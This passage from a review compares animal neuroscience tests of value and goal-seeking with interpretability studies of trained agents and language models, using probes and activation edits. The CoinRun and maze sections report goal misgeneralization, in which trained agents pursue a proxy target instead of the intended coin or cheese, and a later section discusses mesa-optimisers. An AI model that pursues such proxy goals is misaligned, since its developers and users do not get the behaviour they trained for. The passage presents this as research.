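The signal must also affect where the animal goes, and the evidence that it does is thin. In *The medial prefrontal cortex is required for prospective navigation*, Lee, Cho and Jo (2026) used a water maze in which the escape platform moved around a circle by a constant angle on each trial, so the animals could anticipate its next position. They conclude from the effects of permanent lesions that the medial prefrontal cortex is necessary for this kind of navigation. This is compatible with what Sajid and colleagues found, that mice could avoid shocks without the area, since those mice did not have to work out a new destination. But a lesion removes every signal in the area, so the animals might have been unable to learn the rule or remember the last position, rather than unable to represent the next goal.

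Neither Sakamoto and colleagues nor El-Gaby and colleagues altered the activity of the goal-selective neurons they recorded. El-Gaby and colleagues propose activating only the neurons linked to one step in the mouse's behaviour. If their account is right, the mouse should become more likely to take that step at a predictable point in the loop, tens of seconds after the stimulation ends.

In an equivalent test in the cursor maze, the experimenter would replace the activity pattern for a goal at the top right with the pattern for one at the bottom left while the monkey waits. If the pattern represents the target the monkey is pursuing, the monkey should move the cursor to the bottom left, going around any blocked squares and using whichever forearm twists currently produce those movements. If the pattern represents only the first step, the cursor should start in the wrong direction and then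 turn back towards the top right. If it represents expected reward, the monkey might respond faster or slower but should have no reason to head for the bottom left. Changing one neuron among hundreds probably could not redirect the cursor, so the experimenter would have to change the activity of many at once.

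## Value estimates and prediction errors inside trained agents

The cursor-maze test would require changing the activity of many neurons at once, which is much easier in an artificial network. A researcher can record every unit, set any of them to any value and rerun the same episode with nothing else changed. Researchers use a probe, a simple classifier or regression, to read a variable from a network's activity, much as they decode neural recordings. They use an activation edit to change the activity while the network runs, much as they stimulate or silence neurons in an animal.

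### Value in an actor-critic network

In many actor-critic agents, the actor and the critic are two outputs of one network. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used an agent of this kind to play CoinRun, a simple video game. Most of the agent's layers form a shared body, which turns the screen image into a pattern of activity. The actor and the critic are two smaller networks that both take that pattern as input.

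The training program runs the game, records the rewards and value estimates, and then calculates the prediction errors outside this network. It uses the errors to adjust the network's connection weights. The network never receives them as an input, so there is no particular reason to expect a dopamine-like signal inside it.

The value estimate is easy to find because the network outputs it, but the actor doesn't use that output. Editing the layers shared by the value output and the actor can change both the value estimate and the move, so changes in both don't show that one caused the other.

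### An actor and a critic that disagree

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin, worth 10 points, was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found the same behaviour.

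Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned by comparing its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

In a follow-up test, the agent could pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor heading for the places with the highest estimated value should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times. This evidence comes from the network's outputs and the agent's behaviour, not from a probe or an activation edit.

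A prediction of where the agent would go based on the value estimate would therefore have been wrong. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value being at the wall. However, training episodes ended at the coin, so the network had never seen the area beyond the wall. The critic's lower estimate there may simply be an error on an unfamiliar image.

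### How the training objective shapes the shared body

An actor and a critic often share network layers, so training one can change the activity that the other uses. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) examined this in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* by training two networks to solve the same maze. They copied the maze from other researchers' work with mice, in which six two-way choices lead to the goal.

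One network used DQN, a method that estimates the value of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. The other used PPO, the actor-critic method from the CoinRun experiment. The two networks were identical apart from their outputs.

The researchers then compared the networks' activity at pairs of places in the maze that either shared the same best action or were equivalent because of the maze's symmetry. For example, in a two-by-two grid with the goal at the top right, the top-left and bottom-right squares are mirror images. Both are one move from the goal, so they have the same value, but the best move is right from the top-left square and up from the bottom-right square.

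In the DQN network, symmetric places produced similar activity, while places that shared a best action did not. The PPO network showed the opposite pattern, even in the critic's own layers. Its critic also learned a less accurate map of value than DQN did. Halvagal and colleagues conclude that the actor's training signal had dominated the shared layers.

Overlap between the two kinds of pair cannot explain the PPO result, because only 5% of the pairs with the same best action were also symmetric. PPO and DQN also collect their training data differently, so the team tested a third method, which collects data as PPO does but learns values as DQN does. Its activity resembled DQN's, which suggests the training objective caused the difference.

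The analysis compares patterns of activity without using a probe or an edit, so it doesn't show that the PPO network lacks information about value. The critic must get its estimates from somewhere in the shared body, and the information could be in a small component of the activity that has little effect on overall similarity.

The difference may affect later learning. In five of six pairings of Atari games, DQN agents scored higher on one game if they had first trained on the other, although one of the gains was negligible. PPO agents scored higher in only one of the six. Each result averages just three training runs, and Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational.

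### Comparing late layers with the orbitofrontal cortex

The layers just before a network's output may model the orbitofrontal cortex and the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Moneta, Grossman and Schuck (2024) argue in *Representational spaces in orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that both the brain regions and these layers combine value with task state. A task state is the information an agent needs to predict outcomes, including things it cannot currently see, such as which rule applies.

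In one brain-imaging experiment, people learned the values of four colours and four directions of motion. They then chose between moving, coloured stimuli, and a cue told them whether colour or motion counted. Activity in the parts of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex that responded to value also differed depending on this context. Value could not explain the difference, because the two contexts had equal values. When the context signal was stronger, the value signal tended to be stronger too.

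Networks trained to maximise reward also represent more than value. In a DQN that played Atari games, the last layer grouped screens partly by their value and partly by how they looked or what strategy they required. Late layers of AlphaZero, a chess program, contained information about whether the player was in check and whether the opponent could capture the queen. In another network, which learned to find rewards in a spatial environment, only 10% to 50% of units were selective for value. These findings come from analysing the networks' activity without changing it.

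A variable can be read from a network's activity even when each unit responds to several variables. Suppose one unit's activity is value plus context and another's is value minus context. If value is 0.6 and context is 0.2, the units' activities are 0.8 and 0.4. Neither unit is a "value neuron", but a later layer can recover value exactly by taking half their sum, and context by taking half their difference. Setting either unit to zero would disrupt both variables.

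The comparison with the brain is still mostly an analogy. Moneta and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have directly compared late layers with activity in these regions. One of those studies found that a DQN's late layers represented abstract features of Atari games, such as the ball's position, but found no link between those layers and activity in the corresponding regions of people's brains.

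### Learning while the weights stay fixed

The CoinRun agent has no memory of earlier images, so it can learn only when the training program changes its weights. A recurrent network feeds some of its activity back into itself at the next step, which lets it adjust to what has happened during an episode. After training on many related tasks, such a network can learn a new one through changes in its activity alone. Jane Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the prefrontal cortex learns in a similar way.

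A recurrent agent of this kind can have two prediction errors. The training program calculates one outside the network to set the weights. Once the weights are fixed, the network must use each new reward to revise what it expects, and a signal like a prediction error could arise in its activity as it does so. But the network could also revise its expectations without calculating an error. For example, after receiving three rewards from four tries, it could store those two counts and estimate the chance of reward as 0.75.

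Large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text, can also learn from a prompt without any change in their weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for prediction errors in Llama 3 70B while it played a simple game. The model chose left or right to reach one of two states, then chose again to receive a reward. The prompt recorded its earlier choices and their results.

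The model often learned the best strategy. Its choices fitted a temporal-difference model better than one that considered only immediate rewards. To search its activity, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite the activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then looked for features that rose and fell with the temporal-difference model's prediction errors. The best match had a correlation of 0.58, which means the feature and the errors shared about a third of their variation.

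This search served the same purpose as a probe, and the team then edited activations. Setting the feature to zero before each choice made the language model perform worse and behave less like a temporal-difference learner. Zeroing the feature with the weakest correlation did not make the model behave less like one. Holding the prediction-error feature at a strongly negative level weakened the signals for both values and errors in later layers.

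The edits show that the feature matters in this task, but not that the model learns from it. They were made just before a choice, so the feature might have affected that choice directly. A closer equivalent of the dopamine stimulation by Steinberg and colleagues would be to raise the feature's activation only when an outcome appears, then test whether the model becomes more likely to repeat the choice that led to it.

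A temporal-difference signal can also track something other than reward. In another experiment, Demircan and colleagues gave Llama a sequence of names produced by a random walk through a hidden network of connected points, with no rewards. They found a feature that correlated at 0.60 with the errors a learner would make in predicting which points it would later visit. Zeroing the feature reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the next point from 24.3% to 18.9%. Like the dopamine signals for unexpected flavours, this feature may reflect how unexpected an event is, regardless of how good it is.

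### "Value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" in language models

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for value in models answering questions, mostly in mathematics. They defined value as the probability that the model would eventually give a correct answer. They trained a probe to predict this from a layer's activity, then removed the inputs the probe relied on least. The probe worked about as well with less than 1% of its inputs, and they called the remaining units "value neurons".

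Before a model began its answer, the probe predicted success only moderately well. Its average score was 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Question length alone scored 0.62, and for one of the four models it predicted success better than the value neurons did. The probe may therefore be partly detecting simple signs that a question is hard.

Xu and colleagues also used activation edits. They set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero in a version of the model Qwen 2.5, with these results:

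| Test | Normal accuracy | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC (science questions) | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions (factual recall) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Zeroing the same number of random units barely affected accuracy on MATH500. In another layer, zeroing the value neurons reduced it to 1.2%.

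The edits show that these units matter for reasoning. But such a large loss is surprising if the units carry only an estimate of success, because a trained actor-critic agent can act without its critic. The model may use the estimate to guide its reasoning, or the units may also carry other information it needs. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that some of the units may have unusually large activity, which could make zeroing them especially disruptive.

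The only evidence for the "dopamine neurons" in the same study comes from a probe. To measure prediction errors, the researchers stopped an answer after each paragraph and had the model complete it several times. If three of ten completions succeeded when started before a paragraph and eight of ten when started after it, the paragraph's error was 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, ignoring discounting. They then trained a probe to predict these errors from the model's activity.

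When Xu and colleagues used the probe to pick the best of four candidate paragraphs at each step, average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for picking at random, so the information is useful to a program that reads it from outside the model. They did not report zeroing the dopamine neurons to test whether the model itself uses them. They did find that zeroing value neurons in earlier layers made the prediction-error probe fail in later layers.

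### Value that a model represents but may not use

Editing a signal inside a model can change the model's behaviour even if the model doesn't normally rely on that signal. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, studied a direction in language models' activity that separated good from bad outcomes in a maze. Pushing the activity along this direction changed the models' actions. But removing the direction left the ordinary effect of the maze's cues almost intact, so before any training on the maze, the models hardly relied on it.

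After reinforcement learning on the maze, the direction predicted the remaining reward much better, and the model's actions depended on it more. Activity along it still varied with how the model had learned of an outcome, as well as with the outcome itself. Li and colleagues therefore consider the direction related to value but not a pure measure of it. Their evidence comes from reading the activity and making two kinds of edit, and comparing those edits is more informative than considering either alone.

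An edit based on a probe can also fail if the probe and the agent rely on different units. Suppose two units each rise by 1 when an action's value rises by 1, but the second also varies for unrelated reasons. A probe will rely mainly on the first because it tracks value more closely. If the layers that choose actions use only the second, raising the first will change the probe's estimate but not the agent's choice.

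*Represented but Not Used* (2026) addresses this problem in language-model agents in a grid and on a shopping task. It learns how activity normally changes when the available actions differ in value, then edits the activity to copy that change. It compares this with edits of the same size along the probe's direction and in random directions, since a large enough edit in any direction might disturb behaviour. If only the edit that copies the normal change redirects the agent's choices, the agent uses value, and an edit based on the probe alone would have missed this.

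## Targets and plans inside trained agents

A value estimate doesn't specify a destination, so researchers have also looked inside trained agents for activity that represents a goal's location or the route to it. If some activity marks the location of a piece of cheese, the agent may have detected cheese there, may rate that place as good, or may be heading there.

Moving the mark, like moving the real cheese, would probably redirect the agent whether the signal represents a perceived object, the pursued target or value. When the agent ignores the cheese, a signal for a perceived object should still mark the cheese, but a signal for the pursued target should mark where the agent is going instead. A value signal should change with how much the cheese is worth.

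### The maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was an early search of this kind. It studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere after training, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead.

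The team examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, and a statistical model based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which shouldn't matter to an agent that has to walk around walls. The cheese may attract the agent more when it looks close, but the evidence is weak, because leaving this distance out lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

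The network turns the image of the maze into channels, which are grids of numbers laid out like the maze, so a high number can mark something at the matching place. In a layer about halfway through the network, the researchers found by eye that 11 of the 128 channels marked the cheese.

To test these channels, they copied in activity from other mazes while the network ran. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour largely by carrying the cheese's location, but they also carry some other information. The difference was much smaller across all the open squares of 30 mazes, where the action probabilities changed by an average of 1.26% and 0.88%, respectively.

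The researchers then moved the mark by hand. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often drew the agent to the matching place. They scored each attempt by how likely the agent was to make the right moves along the shortest path:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here t is the number of moves in the path and π(a_i | s_i) is the probability of the right move at each square. If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 on a three-move path, their product is 0.27 and the score is about 0.65.

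In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. These scores can make the edits look more effective than they were, because a score of 0.695 on a ten-move path means the agent has only about a 3% chance of making every move correctly, although it might still arrive by a detour. The edits worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese at a place worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

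The channels that Mini and colleagues describe as representing a goal seem instead to mark where the agent perceives cheese, while other parts of the network seem to determine whether it goes there. Activity copied from a maze with cheese near the top right drew the agent to that place, but activity copied from a maze with cheese far from that corner did not. The agent responds to real cheese in much the same way.

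Another edit supports this reading. The researchers measured how the layer's activity differed with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted that difference while the agent ran. The agent became much less likely to seek the cheese, and it often behaved just as it did when the cheese was hidden. The researchers conclude that the edit probably stops the network from detecting cheese at that location. Adding the difference did not make the agent seek cheese more, as it might have if the difference represented the cheese's value.

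A similar edit for the top-right corner more plausibly changed a target, because there is no object there to perceive. The team compared each maze with a version in which the agent could get farther into the corner. Adding the difference in network activity between the two mazes drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. The two mazes looked different, so this edit too may have changed perception, by making the network detect an open path.

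### Probing and editing a Sokoban agent's plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a marked square. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several teams have studied a recurrent agent for this game, based on a 2019 design by Arthur Guez and colleagues. The agent's network runs its three layers three times before every move, and it learned from rewards without a built-in model of the game.

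Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained one probe to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that this would never happen. Both did far better than probes that received only the board, so the network had already computed much of its own future behaviour.

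Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to marked squares. The agent built these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, and sometimes replaced an unworkable route with a longer one.

To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built 200 levels in which it could walk to the boxes by a short or long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or long path. They added the probe's "never" pattern along the short path and the pattern for the first step of the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of the walking levels and 56% to 81% of the box levels. With random patterns of similar size, it did so in about 28% to 34% of the walking levels and 4% to 32% of the box levels.

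The agent still solved the level, so the edits changed its route but not what it was trying to achieve. They may have done this by changing its perception, because an agent that detected a wall across the short path would also have taken the long one.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, made similar edits on difficult levels from a standard collection. The table shows how well each probe predicted behaviour and how often an edit based on it worked. The F1 score combines the share of a probe's predictions that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. The best case counts an edit as successful if any of the alternatives the researchers tried took effect.

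| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edit success, average | Edit success, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next marked square | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The edits in the last row come closest to testing the pursued target, and they rarely worked. The network may have no separate signal for a box's destination, or the probe may have relied on the wrong units. When the researchers stopped imposing a poor route, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. This is the expected result if an edit changes the next step but not the target.

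### Extra time to think

The agent's plans improve if it has more time before it moves. Bush and colleagues kept it still for the first five steps of a level and found that the decoded routes then predicted its later behavior better. Taufeeque and colleagues found that keeping it still for six steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. In levels that the agent could solve only with the extra time, it put the first box on a marked square about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

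The agent also gives itself more time to think by sometimes walking in circles early in a level, although each step carries a 0.1-point penalty. Giving it six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of this early circling. Versions trained with a smaller penalty for standing still did so more often, but the total number of wasted steps stayed about the same.

The decoded plan was also worse than usual when the agent began to circle, and it improved faster per step during circling than at other times. Together, these results are good evidence that circling gives the network time to plan. Jensen's agent similarly learned when a rollout was worth the delay.

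### How the Sokoban network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan directly from individual channels. Each of these "path channels" represents movement in one direction or a combination of directions. If the agent plans to push a box down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active at the first two squares and a "right" channel at the next two.

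When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. Editing the channels for box movement changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the earlier probe's best result.

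The network builds a route from short fragments that start beside the boxes and the marked squares, and its connections extend them square by square until they meet. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases it. The "never" edits that Bush and colleagues made may therefore have worked like an imaginary obstacle. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, the more active one suppresses the other. After the researchers multiplied the strength of the route-extending connections by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

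Eight other channels mainly encode the locations of the marked squares, and some also encode those of boxes or the agent. The network therefore represents the objects on the board and the routes it plans between them in partly separate channels.

The path channels also resemble action values, since positive activity spreads from the marked squares, negative activity spreads from obstacles, and the strongest activity determines the move. However, their activity does not fall as a route gets longer. A value should fall, because the agent loses 0.1 points per step, which adds up to 0.4 on a four-step route and 0.8 on an eight-step route.

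The network selects short routes because their fragments meet sooner. If a route grows by two squares each time the layers run, a four-step route is complete after two runs and can suppress an eight-step route, which needs four. The researchers used this timing difference to make the agent take the longer of two routes. This result makes it hard to treat the path channels as ordinary value estimates.

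Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, a term that Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that pursues goals through internal reasoning. There is strong evidence that the network builds routes and discards bad ones, but it is less clear that it represents a goal apart from those routes. The general aim of moving boxes to marked squares seems to lie in the connections that start route fragments there, and a particular box's destination may be just where its route ends.

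The 2024 study also found no estimate of how good each plan was. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the best. The 2025 finding that routes compete partly counters that conclusion.

### Foraging from memory

The maze and Sokoban agents can see the whole board. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents that have to find their way back to places they can no longer see. ForageWorld, their game, is a 96-by-96 grid with a new layout each time, and the agent sees only a 9-by-11 window around itself. The agent has to eat cows, drink from lakes, sleep and avoid predators. Eating temporarily depletes the food in an area, so the agent has to leave and come back later.

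The reward at each step depends on the agent's health, food, drink and energy:

$$R = 0.1 \times \left(1 + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \text{sign}(x_k - 5)\right)$$

Each x is the level of one of these four resources, and the sign is +1 above 5 and −1 below it. The agent receives a reward of 0.5 when all four are above 5, and 0.3 when one falls below. Eating itself gives no reward, so the value of a cow depends on how hungry the agent is.

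The researchers analysed the agents' movements much as they would an animal's. The agents first walked in widening loops that covered most of the arena, then returned directly to food patches they had found. Agents without recurrent memory did much worse. To find out what guided the return visits, the team fitted a statistical model to the agents' choices of patch, treating each choice as made 50 steps before the meal. The agents preferred patches that they had visited more recently and where they had eaten less, seen more cows and met fewer predators. Nearby water did not affect their choices.

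Most of the evidence for planning inside the network comes from decoding. From the network's activity at one moment, the researchers could estimate the agent's position, relative to its starting point, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future. These estimates were better than a baseline calculated from how far the agent moved on average.

That baseline is too weak to establish planning. An agent at the eastern edge of the arena will probably be farther west 100 steps later, whether or not it planned to go there. A decoder that reads only the agent's present position might therefore predict its future position better than the baseline. A stronger test would measure whether the network's activity predicts future position better than the agent's current position and direction of travel do.

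Training on reward alone also didn't produce the position signal. The researchers had given the network the extra task of outputting the agent's position. Without that task, position could be decoded no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas.

The return visits are good evidence of memory, since the agents could not see the patches when they set off. The preferences show what made a patch attractive, which is closer to its value than to a target. A decoded future position might be only a point along the way. Editing the position signal would not establish whether the agent represents a target either, because the edit might change the agent's estimate of its own location rather than where it is trying to go.

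### Agents that receive a goal as an input

A goal-conditioned agent receives its goal as a separate input, so a researcher can change the goal directly, but the agent may still pursue something else. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports that such an agent went to the nearest region whose internal representation resembled the goal's, even when a shorter path to the goal was available. When the researchers made a patch of the environment match the goal's representation, the agent often detoured through it on the way to the actual goal.

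The edit changed the agent's route by making another place resemble the goal, while the goal input stayed the same. The paper describes this resemblance as an implicit reward. The representation therefore seems to encode a valued place more than a fixed target.

*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a complementary design, in which researchers gradually add noise to an exact goal representation and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. They compare this with changes to how the agent represents its current state. This can test whether the goal representation or the state representation limits the agent's performance.

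### From small agents to language models

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a goal inside GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model received a grid as text and chose one move at a time towards a goal square. A probe applied before the model began to reason identified 83% to 99% of goal squares, depending on grid size, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two squares from the real one, even in the largest grids.

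After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of a probe for the model's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. A target signal should last until the agent arrives, but the grid was still in the prompt, so the model may not have needed to keep the goal's location in the activity the researchers measured.

The model's moves were broadly consistent with the decoded maps. On average, 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been correct. This suggests that the model was often moving toward the goal but represented the goal's location, or its own, slightly wrong. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only four possible moves and the same move can be right for many nearby goals.

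An object could also attract the model without being its goal. Some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its unnecessary moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The location of such a key might be as easy to decode as the goal's, so decoding a location would not show which object the model was pursuing.

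The team also copied in activity from runs in which the goal or the agent was on a different square. This changed the model's choice of moves only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model processed the grid or just before it gave its answer. Neither edit isolates a target, because replacing every layer at the grid changes perception, almost as if the model had been shown a different grid, and replacing every layer just before the answer may only copy over a finished decision.

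The smaller networks were easier to study partly because their channels have the same layout as the board, so a researcher can look for the cheese, or for a planned push, at the matching point in a channel. GPT-OSS-20B has no such built-in layout. A linear probe recovered only 39.1% of the squares in 11-by-11 grids, compared with 75.7% for a more flexible probe, so the edits that worked in Sokoban may not transfer to it.

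The Sokoban agent shows that training on reward, without a built-in model of the environment, can produce an internal plan that controls behaviour, but not how often this happens. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a non-recurrent network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. In larger models, a failed edit to one layer is only weak evidence that the model isn't pursuing a target, because information about the target may be spread across many layers.

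## Applying the animal tests to artificial agents

A failed edit is easier to interpret when the experiment has already separated the target from everything that usually accompanies it, as the better animal experiments do. Networks suit such experiments in some ways, because an experimenter can copy a trained network exactly, give each copy a different experience and compare the copies without worrying about prior differences between individuals. But several of the animal tests rely on things that a network may lack, such as a body whose needs change or a face that reacts to sugar.

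| Animal test | Network version | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing a value signal during learning or choice | Disturb the value output during training, or remove it afterwards | A policy that does not use the value output |
| Stimulating dopamine neurons at a reward or before a choice | Raise an error-like signal at the outcome or before the choice | The ability to learn while its weights stay fixed |
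| Making one food worthless | Make one object worthless in a separate phase | A way to learn about the object apart from the route to it |
| Replacing a flavour with an equally good one | Replace an object with one that pays the same | Training that depends on which object appears, not only on reward |
| Causing a first shortage of salt | Change a need during an episode | An input for need, goal or reward |
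| Filming reactions to taste | No equivalent | A reaction to reward that is independent of pursuit |
| Offering equal rewards at two ports | Give two objects equal value and cue one of them | Enough memory to keep the target after the cue disappears |

### Removing the value estimate

An agent that chooses actions using only its policy is built to behave the same without its value output, so there is no need to test this. The two-step study in rats suggests a more informative experiment, which compares disturbing the critic, the part that produces the value output, during training and afterwards. Only the disturbance during training should have an effect, by changing what the agent learns.

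Deleting the output can still leave information about value elsewhere in the network. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared agents whose actor and critic shared layers with agents whose actor and critic had separate layers. In PPO agents playing a set of video games, the separate actor's layers carried 37% more information about state value than shared layers did, and the separate critic's layers carried 41% more. The actor may use this information to choose actions, or the information may only be correlated with other features the actor uses, since situations that call for different actions often differ in value too. To find out which, an experimenter would have to remove the value information from the actor's layers and see whether the agent's choices changed.

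Some agents do use the value output to choose actions. Engineers who train language models with PPO usually release only the policy, but Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, also used the value network to generate text. Their program tried several continuations, scored them with the value network and searched further along the promising ones. When the task was to continue a negative passage in a positive tone, it succeeded 34 percentage points more often than the same policy alone. Deleting the value network from this system would therefore change its output, so the result of the test depends on how the whole agent selects its actions.

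### Devaluing one outcome

Rats trained moderately to press a lever for food tend to stop pressing when the food is devalued, but rats trained extensively often keep pressing (*Predictive representations*, 2024). Neuroscientists call the first pattern goal-directed and the second habitual. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) reports that rats' actions remain sensitive to devaluation when experimenters disrupt the dorsolateral striatum, which also supports learning a fixed turn in the plus-maze.

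Setting the reward to zero has no effect on an agent with fixed weights and no reward input, such as the CoinRun agent. It would keep running, but this would not show that it had a habit, because it cannot detect the change. If training continued on the whole task without reward, the agent would learn from its unrewarded attempts, which is ordinary extinction. The experimenter therefore needs a separate phase in which the agent starts next to the object and receives nothing from it.

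Suppose an agent has stored values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for three squares that lead to a red object, and the separate phase reduces the value of the last square to 0. A simple temporal-difference learner still has values of 0.81 and 0.9 for the earlier squares, so it sets off towards the object as before. An agent that works out value from the outcome it expects should avoid the object immediately.

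Deep networks complicate this test because the same connections affect what the agent does at many squares. Learning at the last square can therefore change what the agent does at the first, even if the agent has no representation of the outcome. Adding a second object that keeps its reward would show whether the agent has lost interest generally or only in the red object. The red object should also be out of sight at the start, or the network might apply its new response to anything red.

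The agent must also have learned which object to expect. An agent that learns only from reward prediction errors may never distinguish two equally rewarding objects, so its training may also have to reward it for predicting what it will see.

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a devaluation test that they have not yet run. Two identical copies of an agent learn which response earns which outcome, one with brief training and the other with much more. The experimenter then makes one outcome worthless and tests both copies without feedback, so they cannot learn during the test.

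If an agent keeps responding for a worthless outcome, it may have learned only weakly which response produces which outcome, or a direct link from cue to response may be too strong. Silencing the direct link should stop the response only in the second case. This test works only if the experimenter can tell the two pathways apart, and many networks may not be divided that way. Longer training may also fail to produce habits, since Schulz and Scheuber cite five failed attempts to create habits in people this way.

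### Changing what the agent needs

The rats that ran to the salt lever responded to a change in their bodies before they had tasted the salt again. A network with fixed weights can do something similar only if an input for need, goal or reward carries information about the change. The foraging agents that Simmons-Edler and colleagues studied receive their current levels of food, drink and energy as inputs. An experimenter could stop one of these agents between a lake and a herd of cows that it had visited earlier, then lower only its drink level. If the agent turned towards the lake on its next step, a stored value that did not depend on thirst could not explain the turn.

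However, these agents had often been thirsty during training, so they could have learned a separate response for each level of thirst. The rats had never been short of salt before the test. Keeping an input constant throughout training and then changing it would not reproduce the rats' situation, because training would not have taught the network how to respond to the change. Its response would be arbitrary, whereas rats have an evolved appetite for salt.

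A fairer test would let the agent experience thirst in one setting and discover a new kind of pool in another, while it was not thirsty. The first time it became thirsty near such a pool, it would have to combine what it had learned about thirst and about the pool. The need input would then serve as κ, the bodily-state factor in the model of incentive salience, but the agent would have to learn which outcomes that input should affect.

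### The missing measure of "liking"

Taste reactivity works because a rat's face reacts to sugar already in its mouth, whether or not the rat would work for more. An ordinary trained agent outputs only its moves and perhaps a value estimate. An experimenter might find activity inside the network that rises whenever a reward arrives, but this could be a prediction error or a detector for the reward. Calling it "liking" would require separate evidence, such as the match with human taste ratings that supports the test in rats.

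A language model can write that it enjoyed something, but it may only be continuing the text in a familiar way. Schulz and Scheuber examined a similar problem in a study where GPT-4's scores on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it received accounts of traumatic events and fell after relaxation texts. They asked three models from other developers to predict how a person who had read the same texts would score. The predictions matched both changes in direction and size.

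This means that the questionnaire cannot distinguish a state resembling anxiety from an imitation of how people answer, though GPT-4 may still have had such a state. Reports of enjoyment have the same weakness.

### Two targets with the same value

This proposed experiment is meant to separate value from target. An agent starts one step before a fork, with a red object on one side and a blue object on the other, both always visible. A brief cue at the start shows which object will give a reward and how large the reward will be. The other object gives none, and the agent can visit only one. The reward arrives one step after the agent reaches the object.

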